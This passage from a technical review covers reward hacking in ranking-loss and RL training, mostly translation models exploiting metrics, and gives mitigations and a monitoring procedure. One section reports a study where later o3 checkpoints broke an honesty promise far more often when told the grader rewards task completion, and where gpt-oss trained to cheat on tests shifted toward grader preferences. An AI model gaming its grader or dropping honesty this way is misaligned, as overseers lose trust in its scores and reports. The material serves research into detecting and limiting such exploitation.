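$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is fairly simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and carry no information about any others. The best of $n$ normal draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, so no method can do better than finding the best response that the data cover. Moving further from the reference model uses up more KL divergence without any information to guide it.

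Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and training smaller ones on $M$ of its comparisons, with $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For each small model, they recorded the highest true gain from picking the best of up to 8,192 responses. With a small model of 0.6 billion parameters, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses and trained no generator, so the rule still needs to be tested in training.

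### One translation for every sentence

The curves are averages and don't show what an exploit looks like. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They trained translation models by maximum likelihood in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, then trained them further against one automatic metric at a time. The second stage used minimum risk training rather than a ranking loss. Minimum risk training raises the average score within a set of candidates, here 12 per sentence from beam search.

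These are the changes from English to German when the metric in the first column reached its highest value. A fall of more than 100% means that the metric went from positive to negative:

| Trained against | That metric | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.69% | +0.70% | +0.69% | +4.61% |
| COMET | +13.38% | −14.79% | −3.01% | +13.38% |
| UniTE (with reference only) | +19.11% | −31.69% | −11.51% | +2.66% |
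| BLEURT | +14.96% | −100.00% | −107.48% | −435.00% |
| BARTScore | +92.15% | −100.00% | −176.84% | −574.39% |

The model trained against BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 14.96%, while its BLEU score fell to zero. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, it gave the same translation 689 times. The translation, in German, praises a hotel's location and obliging staff and includes the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". A variant that differed by one capital letter appeared 386 times, so the two made up more than a third of the model's translations.

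BLEURT is meant to measure similarity in meaning, but it gave the hotel text 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores well whatever the reference is. BARTScore had universal translations too. Models trained against it to translate German into English often wrote "Mallorca!" over and over.

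Yan and colleagues attribute the hotel text to the training data of both the translator and BLEURT. They found many similar hotel reviews in the German-English training data, so the translator could already produce such sentences easily. BLEURT's training data also came from translation corpora and included a large amount of synthetic text, which they suggest made it less likely to penalize the same sentences. BARTScore rates a text by the probability another language model assigns to it, which tends to be high for simple repetition. Yan and colleagues didn't retrain the translator or BLEURT without the hotel reviews, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

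When the models translated into English, training against BLEURT also raised their scores on COMET and UniTE, two other neural metrics. When they translated from English into German, these scores improved at first and fell only when training collapsed.

The generator did not visibly exploit BLEU, BERTScore, COMET or UniTE. Training against BLEU or BERTScore changed little, partly because the starting models had been chosen for their BLEU scores. Training against COMET or UniTE gave larger gains and usually raised the other's score too, though BLEU fell in every translation direction. Yan and colleagues think BLEU may have fallen because good translations were worded differently from the references, and they suggest that COMET and UniTE are more robust. The evidence for this is limited because both metrics are built on the same pretrained model and could share a flaw, and because the study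 had no human ratings of the translations.

### Answering in the wrong language

More recent translation models have exploited their scorers more crudely, by writing in the wrong language. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with GRPO on the sum of two scores, BLEURT for accuracy and a second metric for readability. In one example, a Llama model was asked for easily readable Japanese but only paraphrased the English. The output scored 0.99 for readability, although it contained no Japanese. On English-to-Chinese translation, the share of Llama's outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after.

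This happens partly because GRPO adds the scores and standardises the total, so the score that varies more dominates. If two independent scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98. In these experiments, readability varied more than BLEURT. The paper's method standardises each score separately, which reduced the share of non-Chinese outputs to 5.6%.

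A ranking loss alone would not avoid this problem. If the two scores are normally distributed, sorting by their sum matches the order of the more variable score in about 94% of pairs and the order of the other in about 56%, barely better than chance. Candidates that are readable but wrong would still win most comparisons.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, observed the same failure with a language model as the scorer. They trained a seven-billion-parameter judge to reason about a translation and give it a score, looking at one translation at a time. They then used several scorers in turn to train a translator with GRPO. The figures are average ratings from a separate language model for translations from English into seven other languages, and for translations from Chinese into English:

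| Scorer used in training | English to seven languages | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.71 | 85.50 |
| Judge that scores one translation at a time | 8.15 | 89.01 |
| Reward model trained on pairs | 64.93 | 88.86 |
| BLEURT | 82.00 | 88.21 |
| Judge that compares the whole group (GRRM) | 83.86 | 89.85 |

Training with the judge that scored translations one at a time improved translation into English but ruined translation from English into other languages, because the translator started writing its output in English. The reward model trained on pairs led to the same mistake, though less often. Both had been trained only on Chinese-English examples, but so had GRRM, which didn't cause this failure, so the limited training data can't be the whole explanation.

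Before it failed, the reward model had looked nearly as good as GRRM. On existing translations from English into Russian, it ordered 66.10% of pairs correctly, against 66.39% for GRRM. But tests like this use translations from ordinary systems, which rarely answer in the wrong language. As in the toy example, the scorer's accuracy on ordinary outputs was a poor guide to its accuracy on the outputs that training would find.

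BLEURT, which had collapsed badly in 2023, worked well here, so a generator does not learn to exploit a scorer's flaw in every run. The generator and the training method were both different, and the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

### What changes with a ranking loss

None of the translation failures above involved a ranking loss, and how far they carry over to one depends partly on what the loss uses from the scorer. A pure ranking loss uses only the order of the candidates, so a scoring error matters only when it reverses a pair. Suppose candidate A deserves 0.9 and candidate B deserves 0.6, and the scorer rates A correctly. If it overrates B by 0.2, training is unaffected. If it overrates B by 0.35, B ranks above A and the loss trains the generator to prefer the worse candidate. An error of 35 would have the same effect.

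This follows from the definition of the loss. It also gives ranking an advantage over methods that use the sizes of scores, because a reward model trained on comparisons learns which response is better but does not reliably learn by how much.

A ranking loss is at a disadvantage when candidates are similar in quality. GRPO raises every candidate that scores above the group's average, so if the scorer swaps the two best of eight, GRPO still raises both. Yang and colleagues' claim that any reversal misleads GRPO is therefore too strong. A pairwise loss on the same two candidates pushes the better one down. Small scoring errors can therefore affect a ranking loss more than GRPO, while very large ones affect it less.

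The source of the candidates probably affects exploitation more than the choice of loss does. Training on a fixed set can directly reward only the flaws that occur in it. With 100,000 inputs and 16 candidates each, a flaw that occurs in one output in 1,000 will appear in about 1,600 candidates, which is plenty to learn from. A flaw that occurs in one output in a billion has only a 0.16% chance of appearing at all. GRPO and online DPO don't have this limit, because they keep sampling new outputs from the generator as it changes.

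The limit is not absolute, because training on one output also changes the probability of others. If the scorer usually ranks longer candidates higher, the generator may learn to write outputs longer than any candidate in the set. The arithmetic about rare flaws is certain, but it is an open question how often generators extrapolate this way under a ranking loss.

Repeated rounds weaken the protection further. Suppose one output in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scorer, and each round multiplies the odds of such outputs by 20, as an error of 0.3 does at β = 0.1. If each round uses the latest generator as its reference model, the share of these outputs rises to 2%, 29% and then 89% over three rounds. Each round also produces outputs that the earlier generator would hardly ever have written, and some of these may exploit other flaws.

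This calculation assumes that the scorer never changes. Gao and colleagues also considered a case in which people label fresh outputs and a new reward model is trained in each of $k$ rounds. They calculated that the final true score would be higher by $b\,d\log k$ if the coefficients of their reinforcement-learning curve stay the same and the distances add up, but they didn't test this. Wang and colleagues cite later experiments in which retraining the reward model slowed overoptimisation, with smaller gains in each round.

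There is some evidence that more candidates per input lead to more exploitation, though only for GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues varied the number of Japanese translations in each group:

| Translations per group | Readability | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

With two translations, readability and accuracy both improved. With more than two, readability kept rising but accuracy fell. This is what we would expect from the argument about selection, but the differences in BLEURT are small.

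A flaw that every candidate shares creates a different problem. If all eight candidates are in English, one still ranks first, and training makes that text more likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit of GRRM, whose scores are relative to the group. The same limit applies to every pure ranking loss, whichever scorer provides the order, because a ranking doesn't show whether all the candidates are bad.

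Two results from earlier sections suggest that generators trained with ranking losses exploit their scorers in practice. In the comparison by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, summaries from the model trained with a plain hinge loss scored highest with the labelling reward model but lowest with the judge. RRHF achieved high reward on LLaMA but produced improbable text. Neither study was designed to measure exploitation. A proper comparison would require training the same generator against the same flawed scorer with both kinds of loss, on equally fresh candidates, and having people judge the results.

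### Stumbling on a flaw and aiming at the grader

The model that wrote hotel reviews had no information about BLEURT. Some of its outputs happened to score well, and training made them more likely. A more capable model could instead infer what its grader probably rewards and aim for that. This is harder to detect, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

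In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no described behaviour to imitate. They call the model reward-seeking if the difference between the copies' behaviour matches the difference in what their documents said the grader prefers.

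To check the method, they trained models to please either the grader, the users or the developer's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which had no safety training. In one test, the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to complete a task. The table shows how often it did:

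| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though its strength varied. Deliberately training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

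Højmark and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on coding and a few related tasks, so their results are not direct evidence about ranking losses. They explain the trend by arguing that working out what the grader rewards is a useful strategy in many different environments. By that reasoning, a summariser trained by rank against a single metric has little to gain from this strategy, since it can learn the metric's preferences as fixed habits. A general assistant trained with online DPO on many tasks and graders is in much the same position as o3 was. If responses aimed at satisfying the grader win more comparisons, a ranking loss will also make them more likely, but nobody has yet measured whether it does so as strongly as reinforcement learning.

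## Detecting and limiting exploitation of the scorer

The training score can rise because the generator is improving or because it is exploiting the scorer, so a higher score isn't enough to tell which is happening. Testing on new inputs with the same scorer doesn't help, because it makes the same kinds of mistakes on them. Detecting exploitation requires a different measure of quality. A second automatic scorer is the obvious choice, but it often shares the first one's errors.

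### Why a related scorer is a weak check

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for evaluating a system's outputs with the same metric that influenced them, or a related one. Its main experiments used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, in which the system generates several translations of a sentence, uses a metric to compare each with the others, and keeps the one with the highest average score. MBR decoding leaves the generator's parameters unchanged but, like training, favours outputs that the metric overrates.

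They had Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, write 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence. The baseline is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step:

| Translations chosen by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Choosing translations by COMET score raised COMET by 1.16 points, while chrF, which measures overlap in short strings of characters with a human translation, fell by 3.48. If two ordinary systems differed by that much in COMET, people would prefer the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time. chrF, like ROUGE, penalises correct paraphrases, so its fall doesn't prove that the translations got worse.

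Pombal and colleagues found that COMET and chrF agreed less often on individual sentences when COMET was used to choose the translations. When they compared Tower's 7-billion-parameter model with its 70-billion-parameter one, both with greedy decoding, the two metrics moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. When they compared greedy decoding with choosing by COMET, the metrics agreed on about 63%, and on roughly a third of sentences, COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET still rose by almost two points on average.

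Choosing translations by BLEURT distorted COMET in the same way, though less strongly. The distortion isn't visible in the table because average COMET fell slightly. A developer who trained on BLEURT and checked sentences with COMET would get inflated scores from both. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings of English-to-Chinese translations from the 2024 WMT competition. Choosing by language-model judges was no safer. Using one such judge, Prometheus 2, to choose Chinese-to-English translations raised its own rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78.

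The study also found a milder effect in data filtering, where a metric selects the examples that a translator learns from. Filtering with CometKiwi improved scores on every metric, including chrF, so the translator probably did get better. But each translator scored best on the metric used to filter its data, which made it hard to say which filter was best.

Neither experiment involved training with a ranking loss. Pombal and colleagues expect interference to be weaker through training than through decoding, but they didn't test this. They do cite similar findings by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues for contrastive preference optimisation, which trains a translator towards outputs that automatic metrics rate higher.

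### Correcting an inflated score

The MintAdjust correction estimates what a system's COMET score would have been without interference. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on four other metrics. The training data contains only translations that were not selected using COMET. The forest's prediction then replaces the actual COMET score for the system under suspicion.

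They tested it on Tower's entry to the 2024 competition, which had used COMET for MBR decoding and came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but not in the human one. The figures measure how well each metric agrees with people, both on which system in a pair is better and on how certain that is (1 would be perfect):

| Metric | All pairs with Tower | Pairs with the strongest systems |
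|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| COMET, corrected | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction hardly improved on COMET itself. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866, but Pombal and colleagues found it by comparing many versions on the same test data. The other metrics are also partly inflated, so a correction based on them can't remove all the bias.

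Switching to another single metric would not have helped either. Even with the interference, COMET agreed with people slightly more than xCOMET and MetricX did. chrF, the metric least like COMET, was by far the worst. A check therefore has to be both accurate and different from the training scorer, and these requirements can conflict.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25

The 2025 competition ranked systems automatically with AutoRank, which combined three trained metrics (MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi) with two language-model judges. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that some entrants had optimised these metrics, and that combining metrics was only a partial remedy because their scores are often correlated.

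The human ratings followed in Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a seven-billion-parameter system, had trained with GRPO on a larger version of xCOMET and on a language-model judge that used the same prompting method as AutoRank's judges. It came first automatically in 15 of 16 language pairs, but people ranked it first, or level with first, in only two. CommandA-WMT had used preference training and MBR decoding. A range means that the differences within it were not statistically significant, and the human ranks usually count the reference translation as a competitor:

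| Translation | Shy-hunyuan-MT, automatic | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human | CommandA-WMT, automatic | CommandA-WMT, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean | 1 | 1–3 | 3–4 | 7–12 |
| English to Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 2 | 5–7 |
| English to Russian | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6–9 |
| Czech to German | 1 | 4–7 | 2 | 8 |
| English to Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 8 | 7 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 5 | 8–9 |

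Optimising metrics also seems to have brought real gains. CommandA-WMT ranked above the original CommandA model on AutoRank in all eight of the same language pairs where the competition included both. Its average human score was also higher in six of them, though some of those differences were small. Not all systems that optimise metrics rank lower in human evaluation than in automatic evaluation. Algharb, which used MBR decoding and quality metrics, ranked fourth in the automatic evaluation for English to Chinese and first in the human evaluation.

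The shifts may have causes other than exploitation. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that metrics without information about the target language are likely to miss. That could explain why human annotators gave CommandA-WMT 34.6 out of 100 in this language pair and the original CommandA 74.0. The annotators' preferences may also have affected the scores. A second review of the Serbian translations found that annotators had marked correct passages as errors and heavily penalised some translations only for their alphabet. For English to Maasai, AutoRank used only chrF++, so inflated neural metrics can't explain Shy-hunyuan-MT's drop from first to sixth. Nobody trained the same system with and without the metrics, so the competition's results can't separate these causes.

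For Egyptian Arabic, disagreement between the individual metrics was a warning sign. Shy-hunyuan-MT had by far the best xCOMET score, 0.388 against 0.267 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the judge based on GPT-4.1 gave it 75.0 and Gemini 84.5. The four systems that this judge scored highest were all among the five machine systems that people rated highest, though one of the four was GPT-4.1 itself, which the judge may favour. Averaging the metrics into one rank hid the disagreement.

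### Combining scorers

Training on several scorers at once makes it harder to exploit any one of them. If $k$ scorers have errors of variance $\sigma^2$, and every two of them have errors with correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Averaging four scorers with independent errors halves the standard deviation of the error. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, it falls by only 21%, and by no more than 29% however many scorers are used. An ensemble of similar scorers therefore leaves most of their shared errors in place.

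With a ranking loss, one can also drop every pair that the scorers order differently. If two scorers each independently get 10% of pairs wrong, they agree on 82% of pairs, and only 1.2% of those are wrong. If they make the same mistakes, this filter removes none of the wrong pairs.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, combined scorers to train image generators by reinforcement learning. One scorer, GenEval, is a program that checks whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. When they trained on GenEval alone, the objects were right but backgrounds became simpler or disappeared. Adding the preference model HPS restored richer scenes but slowed progress on each measure. Stable Diffusion 3.5 reached 0.924 on GenEval when trained on GenEval, HPS and a third scorer, compared with 0.976 when trained on GenEval alone. Combining scorers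 reduced and delayed the exploitation, but shortcuts could still dominate in long runs. The evidence for this is example images, without human ratings.

### Repairing the scorer's known flaws

A more targeted approach is to find out how the generator exploits its scorer and add a check for each flaw. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, did this for translation into languages with few existing translations to learn from. Their scorer was a version of MetricX that needs only the source sentence and the translation. It gives 0 to a perfect translation and −25 to the worst. They found five flaws:

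- Wrong language: a Korean translation scored −2.36 when the task was to write Chinese.
- No translation: an English paraphrase of the English source scored −3.08.
- Additions: a Chinese translation with an invented clause at the end scored −2.05.
- Omissions: translations that left out essential information could also score well.
- Self-made references: MetricX can also take a reference as input, so a generator that wrote its translation twice could get the second copy treated as the reference. A half-billion-parameter model learned to do this every time, but larger ones did not.

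The repaired score is −25 for any output that a language detector identifies as being in the wrong language. For other outputs, it is the MetricX score plus 20 times a word-alignment score. An embedding model finds pairs of source and translated words with similar meanings. Precision $P$ is the number of pairs divided by the length of the translation, and recall $R$ is the same number divided by the length of the source. The alignment score is $2PR/(P+R)$. If nine words of a ten-word source have a match in a ten-word translation, the alignment score is 0.90. With the same nine matches in a 15-word translation, it drops to 0.72, which lowers the total by 3.6 points.

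They trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual model, with GRPO on each version of the score. The last two columns cover translation out of seven test languages. SpBLEU is a variant of BLEU, and xCOMET here gives its minimum to outputs in the wrong language:

| Training score | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
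| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| All three parts | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The references averaged 62 tokens. The third row, without word alignment, is a good example of metric interference. It had the best score of all on xCOMET, a neural metric like MetricX, but its spBLEU fell below the level before training.

Over 1,414 language directions, the full method raised spBLEU from 17.27 to 19.49. The average rating from a Gemini judge with access to references rose from 57.25 to 67.03. People also compared the old and new translators on two language pairs. They preferred the new one in 42% of cases and the old one in 24% from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, and the new one in 51% and the old one in 10% from English to Kannada. The rest were ties. This is better evidence than most studies of exploitation provide, since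 it includes human judgments as well as measures other than the training score.

But checks can introduce new flaws. Word alignment gives high scores to words copied from the source, which led to translations in mixed languages, so Liu and colleagues needed a second detector to catch them. The results were also sensitive to the weight on word alignment, and raising it from 20 to 25 lowered spBLEU on the validation set from 19.71 to 16.66. The method also can repair only flaws that somebody has noticed.

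The repair should also work with a ranking loss, though nobody has tested this. If all the candidates for a sentence are in the wrong language, they all score −25, and a loss that skips ties ignores them. This avoids the earlier problem of rewarding the best of a uniformly bad set. The repaired score also worked without reinforcement learning. Training the model to imitate the best of 32 translations, as ranked by this score, raised spBLEU to 18.82, about 70% of the full gain.

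### Capped scores and KL penalties

Capping the score limits how much the generator can gain from any one output. The formula for the best possible generator multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If scores lie between 0 and a cap $B$, training can change the odds between two outputs by a factor of at most $e^{B/\beta}$, and the KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed $B/\beta$. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this kind in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* and report that capping reduced exploitation when a reward model guided a language model's choice of words, without any training.

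The effect of the cap depends on its size relative to β. With $B = 1$, the factor is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1. In the earlier example with three summaries, no score was above 1, yet the string of stock phrases still dominated at β = 0.02.

A cap can also leave the generator too close to a poor starting point. Wang and colleagues describe a model that gives a biased answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. With β = 1, scoring the biased answer 1 and the neutral one 2 raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%. Scores of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. The researchers prove that the best scores under a cap of $B$ are $B$ for outputs above a certain threshold and 0 for the rest. The proof treats the original reward model as correct, so it doesn't cover cases where that model overrates a bad output.

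With a pure ranking loss, capping the scorer's output changes the ranking only by creating ties. Suppose a good summary scores 0.9 and an exploit scores 35. A cap of 0.8 gives both the same score, so training no longer prefers the exploit to the good summary, but the exploit still ranks above every legitimate summary that scores below 0.8.

The KL penalty described earlier is the most common defence against exploitation. Liang and colleagues found that it mainly slowed training. Image generators trained with and without the penalty showed much the same exploitation when compared at similar scores. This makes sense because the penalty depends on how far the generator has moved, not on whether the move was an improvement. Their comparison is qualitative and covers only image generation. The translator that wrote 92% of its output in the wrong language also had a KL penalty, though a weak one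 (β = 0.01).

### Stopping early and retraining the scorer

If quality rises before it falls, one can stop training near the peak. Liang and colleagues recommend this even after combining scorers. But exploitation of GenEval could begin very early in training, which would leave little improvement to keep. Finding the peak also requires a trustworthy second measure, and using that measure to choose the best of many checkpoints is itself mild optimisation against it.

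*RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a peak in a model trained to translate video subtitles. The researchers first trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those of the starting model, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen. The reward model ranked 99.5% of test pairs correctly. They then used it to train the translator with GRPO, and the reward model's scores rose steadily. But by GPT-4o's ratings, the gap between the translator's output and GPT-4o's translations narrowed at first and then widened. The translator had begun to add content that wasn't in the subtitles, and it ended up worse than a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's translations.

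Their explanation is that the reward model had learned only from the starting model's mistakes, and the translator soon made different ones. RIVAL therefore alternates between two steps:

1. Train the reward model to rank the strong translations above the *current* translator's, mixed with some outputs from earlier rounds.
2. Train the translator to score well with the updated reward model, then collect its new translations for the next round.

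A new exploit earns high scores only until the next update, when the reward model learns to rank it below strong translations. Comparisons alone made training unstable from round to round, so Li and colleagues also had the reward model predict BLEU scores. They report better translations than their baselines produced.

The method always ranks the strong translations above the translator's own, so it would penalise the translator even when its translation is better than GPT-4o's. On subtitles, GPT-4o provided both the strong translations and the main ratings, which is another case of interference. The study used CometKiwi as a second measure and compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ones. Retraining the scorer costs more when new labels come from people or a laboratory, and a fixed formula such as ROUGE can't be retrained.

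### A procedure for a ranking-loss run

1. **Before training**, set some inputs aside and save the starting generator's outputs for them. Choose a check that differs in kind from the training scorer and is known to agree with people. If the training scorer is a neural metric, a language-model judge with a precise description of the task is a reasonable choice, since such a judge was closer to the human ranking for Egyptian Arabic.

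2. **After each round**, log the training score, the check's score, the KL divergence from the starting generator, the average length and the share of outputs that fail simple tests, such as being in the right language. Length and language alone would have exposed the translator trained only on MetricX. Also log how often the two scorers disagree on single outputs, because COMET's average hid the distortion that choosing by BLEURT had caused. Keep the scores separate, as AutoRank's average hid a disagreement too.

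3. **Have people read** three groups of outputs next to the saved ones, without telling them which is which: the highest-scoring outputs, those where the training score rose and the check fell, and a random sample. The second group made up about a third of sentences in Pombal and colleagues' main experiment. The random sample is needed to estimate overall quality, because the other two groups are chosen for being suspicious.

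4. **Stop training** if people prefer the saved outputs in the random sample, or if failures on a simple test jump. If only the check falls while the training score rises, as GPT-4o's ratings did for subtitles, pause and have people read more outputs. A fall in a weak metric such as chrF is not enough to stop a run. A small KL divergence isn't a reason to continue, since image generators with a KL penalty developed the same faults.

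5. **Before resuming**, go back to the last good checkpoint, repair or retrain the scorer, and score the candidates again. Retraining should include the current generator's outputs, because the subtitle reward model failed on mistakes it had never seen.

6. **For the final evaluation**, use people, or at least a scorer that influenced neither the training nor the choice of checkpoint. Shy-hunyuan-MT's results show how far an automatic ranking can differ from a human one when a system has trained on related scorers.
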